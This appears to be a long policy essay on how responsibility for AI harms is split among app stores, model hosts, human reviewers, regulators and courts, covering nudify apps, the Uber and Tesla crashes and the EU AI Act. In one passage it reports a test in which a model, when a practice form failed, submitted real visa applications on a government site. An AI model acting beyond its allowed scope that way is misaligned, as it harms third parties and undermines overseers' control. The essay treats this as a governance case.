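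TTP's April findings are more damaging than its revenue figures. Apple and Google ran advertisements for nudify apps in some search results, and when testers typed in a related term, the stores' autocomplete suggested more such terms. TTP also counted 31 nudify apps rated as suitable for minors. According to 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*, Apple sold these advertisements despite its own advertising policy. Apple and Google may not know what happens inside an app, but they know what their customers search for and which apps they show in response, so they had the information they needed and still helped people find nudify apps.

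On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. The apps' makers advertised most of them as face-swapping tools, but his investigators found that they could produce fake nudes. Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps, processing payments and keeping a share of the revenue. He gave them 28 days to explain what they would do and warned of penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. He also wanted them to stop processing payments for the makers and to review their stores regularly so that new apps could not replace the ones they removed.

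TechSpot reported two days later that Google had removed all five of the listed apps in its store. Google said it had also suspended hundreds of others and restricted searches for terms such as "nudify". Apple had removed three of the eight in its store, was closing their makers' accounts and had told four other makers to fix their apps or have them removed. Both companies' rules already prohibited pornography and abusive sexual content, but they acted on these apps only after a public official gave them a list. As with OpenAI and the Kumma bear, the companies were able to act within days once outsiders had found the problem.

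Apple tightened its App Store rules in October to explicitly ban nudify apps, including those that pose as ordinary photo editors (Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules*). Sherman, a campaign director at a group pressing for legal action against the stores, objects that the old rules already prohibited these apps. The new wording could still help, because a maker can no longer argue that its app is only a photo editor, but Apple still has to test apps to enforce it. About two weeks later, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps, many of them mundane-looking, that people could use to make sexual deepfakes. Apple may not have had time to enforce the change by then, so Wired's count is better evidence about the years before October than about the new rule.

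### Sites that host models

Some people make deepfakes without an app. They train an open-weight image model a little further on photographs of one woman so that it draws her convincingly. They can then upload this variant to a model-hosting site, where others can download it and make whatever images they like on their own computers.

A model host can see less of the harm than an app store can, because the generated images may never pass through the host's servers. But the host can see a model variant's title, description and sample images, which often have to reveal whose face the variant generates so that users can find it. The host could require proof of consent for every variant that depicts a real person. This would inconvenience some honest users, such as a film studio with an actor's permission, but they could supply the proof.

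A model host also has to act earlier, because deleting a variant only prevents new downloads. By contrast, a court or a web host may be able to shut down a nudify app for everyone if it runs on its maker's servers. Reviewing variants before publication is therefore far more useful than responding quickly to complaints, although the number of uploads makes this difficult. A host that let anyone publish immediately and waited for reports would be relying on the woman in the pictures to discover a file she had no reason to look for.

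### The EU ban and the stores

Until recently, EU law addressed the spread of sexual deepfakes more than the tools that make them. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) gave this as a reason to add such tools to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The Commission's annual review also found a possible gap in that list, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, on the Portuguese government's digital site. Lawmakers agreed on a ban in May 2026, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) described as global outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December.

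The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) places the duty on providers and deployers. A provider can be a company that trains a model or an app maker that builds a product on one. It may not put an AI system on the market that is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also may not put a system on the market if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

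The ban is absolute only for systems built to produce forbidden pictures, although one of Parliament's negotiators called it an "outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. A general image generator that occasionally produces such a picture remains legal as long as its provider has adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives examples, including refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Under the preamble, safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Developers of useful tools therefore don't have to guarantee that they will prevent every forbidden picture, but they can also argue in court over whether their safeguards were adequate.

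The ban closes the most obvious gap in the Grok case. If a chatbot digitally undresses people on request, as Grok did in January, a regulator can now act against the company that supplies it without having to show how the pictures spread. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Most of the face-swapping apps in the Cornell and Georgetown tests would probably be illegal in Europe too, since they had no technical safeguards. For an AI system built into a very large platform, however, the preamble makes the platform's own DSA risk assessment the first thing to examine. The Commission was already investigating whether X had done that assessment properly.

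The ban does not give app stores an equivalent duty. A store that lists another company's app is normally neither its provider nor a deployer, so the Commission has to use the DSA against it. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* that it had sent questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban took effect. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Kommersant's *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, noted that such a request can lead to an investigation and fines but is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

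The two laws can reinforce each other. Before December, a store could treat a nudify app as a breach of its own policy and choose when to act. Now the app may be illegal, which makes it harder for a large store to defend a risk assessment that overlooks it. Smaller platforms do not have to make such assessments and generally have to act only once somebody notifies them. Many nudify sites are small, outside the EU and run by people whom no regulator has identified.

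Model hosts are in a similar position. If an open-weight model can make forbidden images only after retraining, its original developer can argue that the retraining is a significant technical change. Under the regulation, which mentions open-source releases, corrective measures should also be reasonable given how a provider released its system. The person who uploads a variant made for sexual deepfakes is a more natural target for enforcement, but may be anonymous. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models and gateway sites. The Commission could still clarify some of this, since its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

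The ban on use also probably does not cover the most ordinary offender, a pupil at home who uses an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph. Private use does not make him a deployer under the Act, though he may be committing a crime under national law. Police are unlikely to find out until the picture is circulating at school. Before then, the safeguards most likely to stop him are the app maker's filter, which the law now requires, and the app store's decision whether to offer him the app.

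## Users and human reviewers as the last check

If the app maker's filter and the app store's review both fail, the only person left who can stop a harm may be the user or someone the company pays to watch the system. Companies often design their systems to rely on this person and hold them responsible after an accident. Sometimes that is reasonable, but a person can have full formal responsibility and still have very little chance of preventing the harm.

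### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as by intention.

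One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full throughout the accident, they thought there was too much water when there was too little, and they shut off emergency pumps that should have kept running. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

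The crew of Air France Flight 447 had more information, but their instruments misled them too. In 2009 ice blocked the sensors that measure the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent much of their flying time monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

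Elish accepts that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out designers' errors. She also describes accidents in which no moral crumple zone formed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong, and by the time the press noticed, investigators had already spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mostly in the first days after a highly public accident. Her evidence is a handful of famous cases and their coverage, mainly in American media, so it cannot show how often this happens.

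Human oversight is real only if the person could have changed the outcome with what they knew at the time. Whether they had that control is a separate question from who gets blamed afterwards. Someone who missed a fair chance to prevent a harm may still receive blame that belongs partly to others.

### What a person needs to catch a mistake

To work as a safeguard, a person needs time, information, attention, authority and a reason to doubt the machine. The Three Mile Island operators lacked information. The Air France pilots had about four minutes, but the returning alarm gave them a reason to doubt the correct action.

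A reviewer's authority to overturn automated decisions can exist only on paper. If an insurance company tells a clerk to review 200 automated decisions a day, and she has to write a page of reasons for each one she overturns but nothing for those she approves, she will approve most of them.

Attention is the hardest of the five to secure because it declines when a machine works well. *Automation complacency* is the decline in a person's performance when they don't monitor an automated system closely enough, typically because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it among air traffic controllers, in plane crashes and in simulated factories. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they tend to supervise more reliable machines less well.

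A simple example with invented figures shows how much a loss of attention can matter. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 100, and the person at the wheel catches nine in ten of them. One trip in 1,000 then ends badly. Engineers improve the system until it makes a mistake on only one trip in 1,000. If the driver has stopped watching after months without an incident and catches none, one trip in 1,000 still ends badly. A company that still assumed a 90 per cent catch rate would underestimate the danger tenfold. Few people stop watching altogether, but a company cannot measure a supervisor's attention once, with an early version of the product, and assume it will stay the same in later versions.

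### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

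| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding the record of her movement at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
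| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

Uber had limited the car's automatic braking because it relied on the operator to intervene. Its engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they added the one-second delay to let the software confirm the danger or the operator take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound the alarm and slow the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. Even the hardest braking the software allowed was weaker than the car could manage on that road.

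Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo believed that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

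The missing features would also have helped the operator. In the simulation, Volvo's warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, when she was still looking down. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian. After the crash, Uber overcame the technical obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

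Uber's self-driving software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this and trained its operators to watch for them, so in effect it relied entirely on the person in the driver's seat to handle a known hazard.

The operator had a real chance to prevent the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting. The street lights were bright enough, nothing blocked the view, and she could take control at any time by braking or steering. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She had already driven the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

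Uber had reason to know that it could not assume she would pay attention. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber found 18 operators breaking its rule against phones and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The second person had mainly taken notes, but could also watch the road and remind the driver to do so.

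Arizona also relied on the operator. Under an order the governor signed that month, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that they met a few basic requirements, but the state had no process for checking those statements. Companies with a person in the car didn't have to submit anything. When the NTSB finished its report, 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had. Pennsylvania's guidance, which the crash influenced, asks for a second operator or extra training in tests above 25 mph.

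The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not determine legal liability. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but they charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

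The operator only partly fits Elish's definition. Within days of the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges, as Elish would predict. But the operator had more control than the crew of Flight 447, and blaming her was not a mistake. It was unfair that she alone faced prosecution for a death that Uber's design and management had made more likely.

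### A jury divides the fault

A civil court can divide responsibility by percentages, as a Florida jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

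Tesla blamed the crash on the distracted driver, McGee, and denied that Autopilot played any part (Fortune, 2025). McGee, who settled a separate lawsuit, admitted that he was not driving safely but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Judge Beth Bloom let the case against Tesla go to trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she allowed the claim about inadequate warnings partly because drivers might find it hard to learn about Autopilot's risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

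In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, 2025). The verdict against Tesla was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

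The plaintiffs argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the business groups answer that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance system. The groups say braking for objects beside the road could make a car stop for things that aren't there and be hit from behind. They also warn that manufacturers will drop useful safety technology if adding one feature makes them liable for leaving out others.

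False braking is a serious concern, and the same worry led Uber to delay its brakes. But it does not apply to the other two features. A camera that sounded a warning when McGee bent down would not have made the car brake. The groups also argue that nobody needs a warning about an obvious danger. Looking for a phone at 62 mph is obviously dangerous, but it is less obvious that a system which normally slows the car may do nothing while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. A driver who doesn't know that may take his eyes off the road because he trusts the system.

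McGee was a customer, whereas Uber's operator had at least three weeks of training and a supervisor. If Uber could not keep a paid employee's eyes on the road without checking, Tesla had less reason to expect it of every buyer. On the other hand, McGee chose to keep accelerating when he could not see, and the jury gave him twice as much of the fault. A division of this kind avoids the false choice between a reckless driver and a badly designed car. (How courts should divide the damages is a separate question.)

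### Checking what a machine has written

Text leaves more time for checking than a moving car does, but people may still not check it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California lawsuit against an insurer, a lawyer at one of the plaintiff's two law firms used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief. He sent it to colleagues at the other firm without telling them he had used AI. They based the brief on it, and nobody at either firm checked the citations.

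Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute for the court, found in a May 2025 order that about nine of the 27 citations in the lawyers' filing were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist. When he asked about two citations, the lawyers filed a new version that still contained other errors from the AI tools. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. He also admitted that the cases had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he tried to look them up.

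The lawyers had the means to catch the bad citations. They could search legal databases, they had the authority to delete a bad citation, and checking all 27 citations at five minutes each would have taken a little over two hours. But the second firm had no particular reason to doubt research that seemed to come from a fellow lawyer, and the first may have expected the firm that finished the brief to check it. As with the hospital nurses who share an answer before checking it, the two firms did not provide two independent checks. The judge, who was supposed to be able to rely on the lawyers, caught the problem instead. Labelling the outline as AI-generated would have taken almost no effort and given the second firm a reason to check it.

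It was reasonable to hold these lawyers responsible because checking sources is part of their job. That reasoning is harder to apply to people who use a search engine. In June 2026 a court in Munich rejected Google's defence that users can verify its AI summaries themselves.

Some users open the linked pages, but a summary is meant to save them that trouble. If a false summary reached a million people and each took two minutes to check it, they would together spend more than 33,000 hours finding an error that the company could correct once. They also have little reason to suspect an error, since a false summary looks just like a true one. The error may harm someone other than the reader. If a summary wrongly states that a local builder has a conviction for fraud, a reader who hires somebody else loses almost nothing, but the builder loses the work and may never learn why.

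### The school in Minab

Human review matters most in war, where outsiders are also least able to find out how it worked. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. These facts do not establish whether the software proposed the school as a target, or what information the people who approved the strike saw.

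Newsweek described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Some of these officials may want to shift blame to a machine or another department. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault.

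Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. If both statements are true, Anthropic was relying on a safeguard it could not observe.

The amount of checking behind a final human decision can vary widely. At a thousand targets a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each, while seven on duty at all times could have spent ten minutes on each. The pace alone therefore does not prove that the review was hasty. To judge the safeguard, an investigator would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

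More reviewers would not have helped if the information was wrong. If the reports of outdated intelligence are accurate and an old record listed the building as a military site, an analyst who checked the software's proposal against that record would have found that they agreed, however carefully she looked. To catch the error, she would have needed a recent picture or a colleague's warning, and the power to delay the strike while she considered it. If officials ignored warnings, as the press reported, then some people had reason to doubt the target but lacked the authority to stop the strike, or could not reach those who had it.

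### When the user is the right person to check

It can still be reasonable for companies to leave some checks to users, because adults often know things that no developer can. A doctor who asks a model about a drug knows what else the patient takes, and an accountant can tell at once that a generated total is ten times last year's. Making developers guard against every misuse would also take useful tools away from people who handle them well. Drivers would have less reason to watch the road if they never bore any fault for a crash on Autopilot. Adults may also reasonably want to take some risks themselves, for example by asking for blunt advice about their own savings.

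Automation with a human in charge can also be very safe. Elish accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall, despite crashes like that of Flight 447. But airline pilots train for years and share the cockpit with a colleague, while a user who has accepted the terms of service has no such training or support.

Users are most likely to catch a mistake when it remains in place until someone looks at it and they can compare the output with a source other than the machine. Checking must also take less effort than the machine saves. A lawyer who saves ten hours of research by using a chatbot has time to spend two hours checking the citations, but a reader who saves one minute by reading a summary will not spend two minutes opening its sources. The person who checks should also be someone a mistake would harm, or have a professional duty to those it would harm. The woman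 in Tempe and the couple in Key Largo had no control over how closely the driver was watching the road.

Where these conditions are missing, a company can sometimes create them. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber could now check whether its operators were paying attention, which it had previously assumed. These measures suit a small test fleet better than a product with millions of buyers, although the camera and chime are cheap enough for any car.

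A company can also stop relying on the person. Google's self-driving project gave up on cars that would hand control to a human driver only in the most difficult moments, because it concluded that it could not reasonably solve the handover problem. A driver's inattention is then no longer a risk, but the developer must supply every safeguard inside the car.

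## Regulators and courts as the backstop

Parents who see the toy fox on a shelf may assume that the government would not let a dangerous toy go on sale. The toymaker may assume that an official would have objected if its checks were too weak. Regulators and courts can force the other layers to act, but they also depend on those layers, because most of what they know about an AI product comes from the companies that make it.

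### Who does what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to companies that train general-purpose models, to companies that provide AI systems (often built on someone else's model) and to deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains how these duties fit together.

| Role in the Act | In the fox's case | Main duties |
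|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer | Document the model and tell system providers what they need to know; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| System provider | The toymaker | If the system is high-risk: manage its risks, make it accurate and robust, design it for human oversight and write instructions |
| Deployer | A nursery that uses the fox | If the system is high-risk: follow the instructions, monitor it, put competent people in charge and suspend it if danger arises |

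Developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include bad answers about heart tablets, so the Act leaves that risk mostly to the toymaker.

But most of the toymaker's duties in the table, including the demanding ones, apply only if the fox counts as "high-risk". A system can qualify because certain EU product-safety laws cover it, or because its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A talking toy might qualify under the product-safety laws, depending on how toy law treats it.

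Because the rules depend so much on intended use, a company could try to avoid them by declaring that its product is not for anything risky. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make this harder. The provider of a general-purpose system would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not count if those documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

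There is also a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider of a high-risk system must build human oversight into it or specify what the deployer should do. Deployers must generally follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that this duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. A toymaker could instruct the nursery to have an adult review the fox's conversations every day, and the nursery might have no clear duty to do it.

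### What one company must tell the next

The nursery depends on the toymaker for information, and the toymaker depends on the developer. The Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models the information those companies need to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this information is detailed enough for the toymaker to oversee an AI agent or explain its failures. A model provider also can't describe in advance a risk that appears only once somebody connects the model to particular tools.

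Sometimes a customer takes over the provider's duties. If a company sells a general office assistant and a college adapts it to mark exams, which is a high-risk use, the college becomes the provider. Under an amendment passed in 2026, the original company must give the college technical documentation, a description of the system's known limits and failures, and access for testing. But it owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

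The exception makes sense because a company should not have to support a use it has forbidden. But it lets a well-drafted prohibition end the original company's duty to help, while the college still has to meet a provider's obligations without knowing how the system fails. The amendment would work better if a company that relied on such a prohibition also had to look for customers who were ignoring it.

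A different test applies to someone who alters a general-purpose model itself. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat that person as a new model provider if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that threshold, so a small company could undo the developer's main safeguard without taking on a model provider's duties.

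### How much companies check themselves

The Act does not require official approval before an AI system goes on sale. In most cases the provider decides whether its system is high-risk, works out which duties apply and declares that it has met them. These decisions are hard even for an honest company. In a study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of them.

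A European standards committee, whose members come largely from industry, writes the technical standards that are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones. Its standard on accuracy describes ways to measure a system's accuracy but sets no minimum. The code of practice for advanced models similarly lets developers choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate", provided they justify the choice. Twenty-four developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the code when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, while Meta had refused.

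The 2026 amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and a key reason was that the standards were late. Rules for the eight listed areas now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The legislature had relied on the standards committee, so when the committee fell behind, the public lost more than a year of protection.

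Self-assessment is common in European product law. Companies know their products best, and officials could not examine every AI system before sale without long delays. But self-assessment depends on a credible threat of inspection and punishment. The maximum fine for most breaches by a provider is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

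Suppose skipping a proper assessment saves €150,000. A large company facing a €15 million fine would lose money on average by skipping it if the chance of that fine were above 1 per cent. A toymaker with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, so it would save money by skipping the assessment even if the fine were certain. The authorities would have to rely on their power to take the fox off the market, which would cost the toymaker much more.

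Regulators also have to divide the work among themselves. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as well as systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If a parent complained about the fox, the national authority could investigate the toymaker, but the AI Office would be responsible for dealing with a fault in the model. Each could wait for the other to act, as the developer and the toymaker might.

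These authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without warning and in some cases read source code, but they rely heavily on companies' own filings and reports of serious incidents to know where to look. A company has to report an incident when it can establish a causal link to its AI, which is difficult if one firm's model and another firm's tools combined to cause the harm. The provider of a high-risk system must then investigate, but the Act does not specifically require it to report what it finds. Whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on a model can also complain, and a scientific panel can raise an alert.

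The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. It paid senior technical specialists between $52,000 and $109,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, while METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, offered research engineers $200,000 to $340,000. The office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent companies questions about three weeks later, as Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute recounts in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). It needs enough specialists to judge the companies' answers.

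### Washington's preference for liability

The Trump administration has preferred *liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm, to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, 2026). He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

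At the end of September, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action followed a disclosure by Anthropic about a test in which one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them.

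On 9 October the task force warned that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it did not specify the consequences. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers. Within days the task force had asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group also faced a deadline of about four months.

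The task force needs such a process because it depends on companies to tell it what has happened. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now decide how, when and what to report when their models break out. After the attack on Hugging Face, developers disclosed a series of similar incidents, often weeks or months late. In some cases they did so only after independent researchers had found the problem (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

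A company that expects punishment has a reason not to report incidents. The task force changed its approach on 12 November, when officials at a White House meeting urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report critical incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, called this a turnaround from the October warning.

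The change is defensible if it protects the act of reporting, but it would be harmful if a company could avoid all consequences for a careless test by reporting it promptly. A sensible compromise would keep penalties for the original carelessness, reduce them for companies that report quickly and increase them for those that hide an incident. The advice concerns action by agencies, so it would not by itself stop a victim from suing.

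### Amodei's plan and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules that apply before harm occurs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he proposed that Congress require the leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

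Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Anthropic could gain from rules that it already follows and its rivals do not. That does not make the rules bad, just as Sacks's objection is not wrong merely because developers that do not follow such rules might benefit from it. The concern about small rivals is weaker if the rules apply only to developers of the most powerful models, who already spend enormous sums on training, but stronger if the government lets the leading companies decide what counts as an adequate test.

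*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, now before Congress or in draft, that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to test models. The draft SAFE AI Act would have the government test models itself, with evaluators inside the companies. This would reduce the regulator's dependence on others, but the government would have to compete for the same scarce specialists as the EU's AI Office. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

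In the meantime, the task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### What the states have done

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect people from unsafe AI.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as passed, is the clearest American example of dividing responsibility between developers and deployers. It covered systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give their customers the information needed to assess a system's effects. The companies using the system had to carry out that assessment, run a risk-management programme and tell people when AI was helping to decide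 about them. The law gave each party tasks that suited what it knew, but legislators postponed it before it took effect, so there is little evidence about how well the division works in practice.

California puts more of the burden on developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still blame each other.

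### Who acts when each bears part of the loss

Liability can stop free riding by making a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on somebody else, but whether it does depends on how the law divides the loss. Suppose a fault in the fox will cause £100,000 of harm unless someone prevents it. Either company could prevent it alone, the developer by spending £10,000 to improve the model or the toymaker by spending £30,000 to build its own filter.

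The developer is the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). To prevent accidents without wasting money, the law should make this party bear the loss, since it will then spend £10,000 to avoid paying £100,000.

Now suppose a court would make the developer bear only 5 per cent of the loss and the toymaker 95 per cent. The developer won't spend £10,000 to avoid losing £5,000, so the toymaker will spend £30,000 to avoid losing £95,000. This keeps the child safe, but it costs three times what the developer would have had to spend.

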